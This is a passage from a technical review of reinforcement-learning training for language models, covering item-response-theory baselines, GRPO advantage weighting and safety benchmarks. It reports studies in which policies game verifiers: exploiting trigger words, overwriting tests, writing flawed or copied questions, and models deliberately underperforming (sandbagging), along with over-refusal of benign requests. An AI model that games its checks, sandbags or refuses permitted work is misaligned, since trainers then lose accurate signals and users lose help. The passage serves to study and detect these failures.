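Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but moderately related to contextual harm (0.65).

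Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering benign requests that look harmful. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

Fitting a model directly to all the individual responses also gave clear evidence against a single dimension. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third improved them less, and a fourth improved them little. Two dimensions were best by one statistical criterion, so the evidence for at least two is stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

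A single ability can work better within one benchmark. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a single-ability model to each of six safety benchmarks. The resulting rankings of models correlated with the rankings by raw score at 0.97 or higher. On one benchmark, however, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Prompts that easy would rarely produce mixed groups in training.

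### What one ability would get wrong

Suppose a safety batch contains harmful requests, which the policy passes by refusing, and benign lookalikes, which it passes by answering. Both types start with a pass rate of 0.50. The policy then becomes stricter, which raises the log-odds of passing by 1 on harmful requests and lowers them by 1 on benign ones. If three quarters of the batch is harmful, a Rasch model that updates only the shared ability changes as follows.

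| | Old baseline | New true pass rate | New Rasch baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Benign requests | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The item response model treats greater strictness as a general improvement. On benign requests, its baseline is less accurate than before the update, and the mean squared advantage is 61% above its minimum. If the batch were half harmful and half benign, the gains and losses would cancel and the ability estimate would not change, despite the large shift in behaviour.

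These errors add noise and make a scheduler's predictions inaccurate, but they do not themselves make the policy refuse too often. Here the scheduler would predict that the policy answers 62% of benign requests, when it answers only 27%. Updating each prompt's difficulty would correct these errors only gradually.

Two simple changes would help. The model could allow negative discriminations, so that a rise in strictness lowers the predicted pass rate on benign requests. In the single-dimension fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, OR-Bench-Hard had the opposite sign to the refusal benchmarks. The trainer could also keep separate abilities for harmful and benign prompts, since judging a response already requires knowing which behaviour to reward. Skills derived from text, as in Duncun and colleagues' FADE, might not separate the two kinds of prompt, because benign lookalikes are written to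 resemble harmful requests.

Equal discriminations are doubtful even within a benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model, which assumes equal discriminations, on all eight benchmarks. But the Rasch model scored better on seven of them under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

### Finished models are not training steps

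Like Krsteski and Meyer's agents, the models in the factor analysis are separate systems, not stages of one policy. A negative correlation across models does not mean that every update trades one behaviour for the other. It may arise because some developers choose stricter refusal policies than others. Within one run, a policy could learn to tell harmful requests from benign ones and improve on both. It could also become stricter early in training and more discerning later, and a fixed set of discriminations would not describe that change.

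Conversely, two abilities that rise together across developers, perhaps because larger models do better on both, could diverge when a trainer rewards only one of them. Measuring correlations within a training run would require testing its checkpoints on a fixed set of harmful and benign prompts, with several rollouts per prompt. The study's data include only one response per prompt, too few to directly estimate a model's pass rate on that prompt.

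Some of the factor structure may also come from how responses were scored. The contextual-harm factor is based mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks in the study that use string matching. Models that phrase refusals in the expected words would do well on both, regardless of how they handle contextual harm. In training, one judge would often score the responses to every prompt, so a factor that reflects differences between scoring methods might disappear.

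## Can the difficulty adjustment be gamed, and would an item model resist better?

No baseline can stop a policy from learning to exploit its verifier's errors. The pass rate p counts every response the verifier accepts, including *false successes*, which do not do what the trainer intended. With any valid baseline, the expected update is ∇p, the direction that raises acceptance fastest. An item response model fitted to the same rewards may predict p more accurately and make the gradient less noisy. But if the policy learns to produce more false successes, the model's estimate of the policy's ability will rise.

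A trainer can change what the policy learns on average only by correcting the rewards, changing how much each prompt counts, or changing which prompts enter training. A baseline can affect how quickly a policy commits to an exploit it samples, as in the experiments by Chung and colleagues, but it cannot make the exploit less rewarding.

Random verifier errors do much less harm than errors the policy can trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, regardless of what the answers look like. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one. The baseline absorbs the constant ρ⁺, and the remaining signal is

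J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

times its normal size. In one study in the survey, a language model that checked mathematics answers had error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, which gives J = 0.50. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction.

Errors that depend on the response are different because the policy can learn to exploit them. The survey describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier also accepted responses containing a trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already produced it, and a baseline doesn't change either of these.

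### Lone successes and Birnbaum's weights

Weighting prompts by difficulty can increase the influence of false passes, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. When one of eight rollouts passes, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation raises that pass's advantage from 0.88 to 2.65, whether or not the answer is correct. Passes on hard prompts are also the most likely to be false. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the policy answers a prompt correctly 2.8% of the time. The verifier then accepts 12.5% of responses on average, or one in eight, and only 22% of those are correct.

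A more accurate pass rate would not remove this problem. In very large groups, the divided advantage is

(r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Testing specialists call the same quantity a *standardized residual*, and they use large values to find answers that deserve inspection, such as lucky guesses. A pass on a prompt with p = 0.02 has a residual of 7, so GRPO would strongly reinforce an answer that an examiner would inspect.

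Birnbaum worked out how much each item should count towards an ability estimate when test-takers can guess. In the three-parameter model, with discrimination a, guessing floor c and pass rate P, the weight is

w = a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

Each answer then moves the ability estimate in proportion to w(r − P). If a = 1 and a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, w is the probability that a correct answer was known rather than guessed. The table uses a four-option question with c = 0.25.

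| Pass rate P | Birnbaum's weight | GRPO's weight, 1/√(P(1 − P)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.33 |

A trainer could multiply r − P by w instead of dividing it by the group's spread. Progress on the prompt with P = 0.30 would then count about a quarter as much as progress on the prompt with P = 0.90. Under GRPO, it counts about two thirds as much.

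Birnbaum's weight discounts correct and false passes equally on a suspect prompt, so at P = 0.30 the policy also learns less from its first real successes on a hard prompt. The weight is calculated with a fixed floor. If the policy learns a trick that the verifier nearly always accepts, P may rise to 0.90 and the weight to 0.96, which leaves almost no protection against the trick.

The floor is also hard to estimate from passes and failures alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor to their two-parameter models improved the fit on only one of eight safety benchmarks by one statistical criterion, and on none by a stricter one. A trainer could measure the floor directly by submitting answers known to be wrong, but would have to repeat the test during training because the floor can change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68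 to 0.17 as the model writing them became stronger.

### How one false label affects a group

With a group mean, a false success also changes the advantages of the other rollouts. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct pass and one false one. After division by the group's standard deviation, the correct pass gets an advantage of 1.73, instead of the 2.65 it would get if the false pass were scored as a failure. Each of the six other failures gets −0.58 instead of −0.38.

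Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured how often this happens. They trained shopping agents in a simulation where a language model generated the web pages and judged whether each purchase succeeded. They then replayed 9,216 attempts in the real shop software. Correcting the labels changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 groups with at least one wrong label. In the other 12, all eight labels were wrong in the same direction, so the advantages were zero before and after correction. Training in the simulator also increased false successes, from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75.

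If an item response model set the baseline before sampling, and the trainer did not divide by the group's spread, a false label would change only its own rollout's advantage. But this would not reduce the average reinforcement of false successes. If all eight rollouts in a group were false successes, for example, a baseline of 0.3 would give each an advantage of 0.7, whereas the group mean would give each zero.

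Predicted pass rates may be more useful for deciding which rewards to check. Mao and colleagues estimated how much each group's advantages would change after a replay, then checked the quarter of groups with the largest expected change. The policy succeeded on 61.0% of test tasks, compared with 53.5% after random checks and 59.5% after checking the groups with the most likely errors. These scores come from one training seed.

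Most of the rule's improvement over random checks came from identifying groups with mixed rewards, and more accurate predictions added less. On held-out groups, the average advantage change was 0.235 with random checks, 0.420 when the rule used the same success probability for every attempt, and 0.471 when it used a text classifier's prediction for each attempt. An item response model could replace the classifier, but the trainer would have to fit it to checked results, because a model fitted to the simulator's labels would reproduce the simulator's errors.

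### Small bonuses and rewards that depend on the group

Trainers sometimes add a small bonus to the main reward, such as one for good formatting. When every rollout in a group fails, only the bonuses differ, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards magnifies those differences, just as it magnifies small differences between rubric scores. Making every bonus ten times smaller would not change the advantages in such a group.

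In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), agents in simulated environments received a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and GRPO's usual division collapsed. In the household simulation ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Their final success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% with bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the bonus.

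A more accurate baseline would not prevent the collapse while the division remained. Dividing instead by a predicted spread, √(p(1 − p)), might help. At p = 0.02 that spread is 0.14, so a 0.01 difference between bonuses would become about 0.07. The trainer would still need a minimum divisor, because the predicted spread also approaches zero on prompts the policy never solves.

Some bonuses, such as a reward for giving a different answer, depend on the other responses in the group. The group mean is then not a valid baseline, because each response affects the other rewards used to compute it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that, in a group of G responses, GRPO weights a response's effect on the others' rewards by −1/(G − 1), while the true gradient weights it by +1. A bonus for pairwise differences therefore keeps none of its intended effect with two responses,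 one third with four and three sevenths with eight.

A prediction fixed before sampling would ignore a response's effect on the others instead of penalizing it, so half of the bonus would remain at any group size. An item response baseline would therefore change what the policy learns here, but not fully fix the problem. The paper's method, Team-GRPO, keeps the whole bonus by crediting each response with what it adds to the group's total reward. In a test of how well a policy matched the distribution of human survey answers, two-rollout GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

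### Ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys

An ambiguous prompt can stay at a scheduler's 50% target throughout training, for example when a question has two reasonable readings and the answer key accepts only one. At the pace of the BASIS runs, a sound prompt would stay near that target for only about 28 steps, as its pass rate rose from 0.4 to 0.6 (a log-odds increase of 0.81).

Suppose the target range for pass rates is 0.4 to 0.6, and a pool of 1,000 prompts includes 50 ambiguous ones with pass rates of 0.5. If 10% of the other prompts are in that range early in training, ambiguous prompts make up 34% of those in the range. If only 2% of the others are still in the range later, the ambiguous share rises to 72%.

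An item response model with discriminations could detect these prompts. An ambiguous prompt has a discrimination near zero because stronger policies do no better on it. Its Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), is therefore near zero, even at p = 0.5. A prompt with a wrong answer key can have a negative discrimination because better policies give the listed answer less often. Squaring a removes its sign, so the scheduler would have to exclude prompts with negative discriminations separately.

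Estimating discrimination takes time. If ability rises by one unit, a sound prompt with a pass rate of 0.50 should reach 0.73, while an ambiguous one stays at 0.50. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 34 rollouts before the rise and 34 after. Training on an ambiguous prompt can also teach the policy the reading used in the answer key, or even a wrong answer in the key, and the prompt would then look sound.

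*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* offers some evidence that trends in pass rates are informative. The 2026 paper uses these trends as one of two criteria to decide which labels to correct during training. In an experiment with 50% noise, the two criteria together selected labels with nearly 100% accuracy, and removing either one reduced accuracy by 20%.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses with 20–30% wrong labels and no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that with up to 30% wrong labels, results usually stayed close to those of clean training, although some models did much worse at 50%. The second paper used the model's most frequent mistake as the wrong label, so the pass rate on a mislabelled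 prompt is the frequency of that mistake. A 50% pass-rate target would therefore favour the mistakes the policy makes about half the time. No published experiment appears to measure how strongly such a target attracts mislabelled prompts.

### Question writers that exploit a difficulty reward

The problem is worse when a model writes the training questions and gets more reward for difficult ones, because it can learn to produce flawed questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict the output of each. The reward for writing a program was one minus the pass rate at predicting its output. Without a filter, the model produced programs whose output depended on random ordering, number formatting or side effects. Accuracy fell from about 0.14 to 0.002, even though the reward used the program's actual output as the correct answer.

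The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. Accuracy reached 0.71 with the filter. Without it, training collapsed under every reward design that Pu and colleagues tried. In a simpler language where every program has one definite output, training with correct rewards did not collapse even without the filter. The filter helped because it rejected invalid questions, which a better difficulty estimate alone would not do.

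Valid questions can also be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write theorems for a prover and rewarded difficult but solvable ones. The theorems became artificially complicated, and over 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". Adding a relevance and clarity score from another copy of the model prevented this.

Changing the shape of the difficulty reward is less reliable. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) uses a reward of 1.1 − p, where p is the pass rate, but sets it to zero when p is very low, to discourage questions with wrong answers. An ambiguous question with a pass rate of 0.5 would still earn a reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

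Questions with equal pass rates can also differ in how much they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the writer when a question's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of reference problems. In a programming experiment, this reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics compared with a difficulty reward. But the writer could game this reward too. When it could see the reference theorem, up to 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

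### Prompt order can delay hacking

The order of ordinary prompts affects how soon a policy starts exploiting its verifier. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, such as tests that the policy could overwrite. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a loophole. When training began with easy prompts, hacking started earlier than under many other orders. Larger groups could also make it start earlier, since more rollouts give the policy more chances to discover the exploit.

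Deng and colleagues' simulator stores two log-odds for each prompt, one for a correct answer and one for a hack, and learns how outcomes on one prompt affect the others. Using runs of a 0.6B model, it predicted the median onset of hacking for unseen 4B training setups with an error of 11.3%. They used it to choose four prompt orders, and hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

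This is similar to a joint item response model, except that better hacking does not count as greater ability. However, it requires a detector that can tell correct answers from hacks, and the chosen orders delayed hacking but did not prevent it.

### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

Even when the number of false acceptances is fixed, how they are spread across prompts can determine whether training suppresses or amplifies an error. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a small transformer that multiplied numbers from 2 to 9. With 64 prompts and only 100 possible answers, they could compute the exact probability of every answer. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on each prompt. The setups ranged from a different wrong answer for every prompt to the same one for all 64.

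In theory, the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the initial model raises the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. The share of false successes among accepted answers would then stay constant. Actual training differs because an update on one prompt changes weights that all prompts share. For exact gradients and very small steps, the log-probability of answer y on prompt x changes at the rate

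(1/N) Σ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))]

The sum runs over all N prompts x′, and the covariance is over the policy's possible answers y′. K is the inner product of the two answers' log-probability gradients, so it measures how much reinforcing one answer also raises the other's probability. Because subtracting a constant from r leaves the covariance unchanged, the result holds for any valid baseline, including one from an item response model.

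To see the direction, consider a wrong answer h with probability π(h) on a prompt whose pass rate is V. Let κ measure how strongly different prompts share the weights that produce h. Through this sharing, the prompt contributes

- κ π(h)(1 − V) if it accepts h
- −κ π(h) V if it rejects h

If κ, V and π(h) are the same on every prompt, training amplifies h when the share of prompts accepting it exceeds V. With V = 0.5, training pushes h down if 16 of 64 prompts accept it and up if 48 do. With V = 0.9, training pushes h down in both cases. This calculation covers only one of several effects, and Li and colleagues found the others were about as large.

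The experiments supported the general pattern. In the initial model, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the accepted probability on an average prompt, a share called the hack fraction. The table shows how training changed this fraction, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training method | A different wrong answer on each prompt | The same wrong answer on all 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
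| Exact gradient, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with eight rollouts | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The +0.028 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.050, and at even higher learning rates training amplified isolated errors too. But hacking was more common with a shared wrong answer in every setting except one, where training diverged. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, hacking no longer depended on how many prompts shared an error, which confirms that shared weights caused the dependence.

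The initial model also matters, because a prompt that rejects h suppresses it only if the policy sometimes gives h on that prompt. When the researchers spread h evenly over all prompts in the initial model, training suppressed it unless every prompt accepted it. A penalty for moving away from the initial model was not a reliable defence. With isolated errors, a strong penalty removed the beneficial suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

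These results affect which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every prompt, plus a different wrong answer on each prompt. They removed either the shared error or all the isolated ones. Either change eliminated the same number of false acceptances, but fixing the shared error gave higher accuracy than fixing the isolated ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The verifier's own average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

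The evidence comes from a 101,706-parameter model with two-digit answers and planted errors. Still, it exposes a weakness of a single ability parameter, because an exploit that works on every prompt raises every pass rate, just as real progress would. Prompt weights could help, since they multiply each prompt's contribution, but the trainer would need to know on which prompts the wrong answer is accepted.

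### Detecting unusual patterns of success

An item response model can also test whether a set of results is plausible. Suppose it predicts pass rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on four prompts. Passing only the two easiest has a probability of 0.40, while passing only the two hardest has a probability of 0.0009. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second is 441 times less likely.

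*Person-fit statistics* measure this kind of surprise. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the answers at the estimated ability:

ℓ = Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

The l_z statistic then subtracts the expected value of ℓ from ℓ and divides the result by the standard deviation of ℓ. In the example, l_z is 0.88 for the plausible pattern and −4.75 for the implausible one.

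The researchers instructed language models to be as cautious as possible when answering a set of harmful requests. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the instruction made the models look safer. The instruction applied to every request, only to requests in the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests with a trigger phrase. The threshold for l_z mistakenly flagged 10% of normal models.

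| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person fit |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

Person fit detected at least 80% of selectively cautious runs under each of the three wordings of the instruction. It largely missed uniform caution, because a model that is more cautious everywhere resembles a normal model with a different ability. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its earlier value detected 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two tests detected 94–97% of runs of each kind. However, these models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

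In training, person fit might similarly reveal an exploit that works on some hard prompts while the policy still fails easier ones. It would probably miss an exploit that works on all prompts, the kind that training amplified most in the multiplication experiments. Comparing the policy's ability with its past ability is also less useful in training, because ability is supposed to rise. A trainer would need a separate set of prompts with thoroughly checked answers to see whether real performance rose too.

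The difficulties used for the test would have to come from trusted results and stay fixed during each check. Otherwise, successful hacks would lower the estimated difficulty of the affected prompts until the pattern looked normal. The item model would also need separate abilities for different subjects, since ordinary progress in algebra but not geometry could trigger an alarm. The threshold would have to be stricter too, because a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms if every step of a 450-step run were checked.

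A flagged pattern does not show which answer is false, so it makes sense to check the surprising passes with a stronger verifier. Subtracting the person-fit score from the reward would be riskier, because the policy could learn to hack only where a pass looks plausible. Deng and colleagues note the same danger in adding a hacking monitor to the reward.
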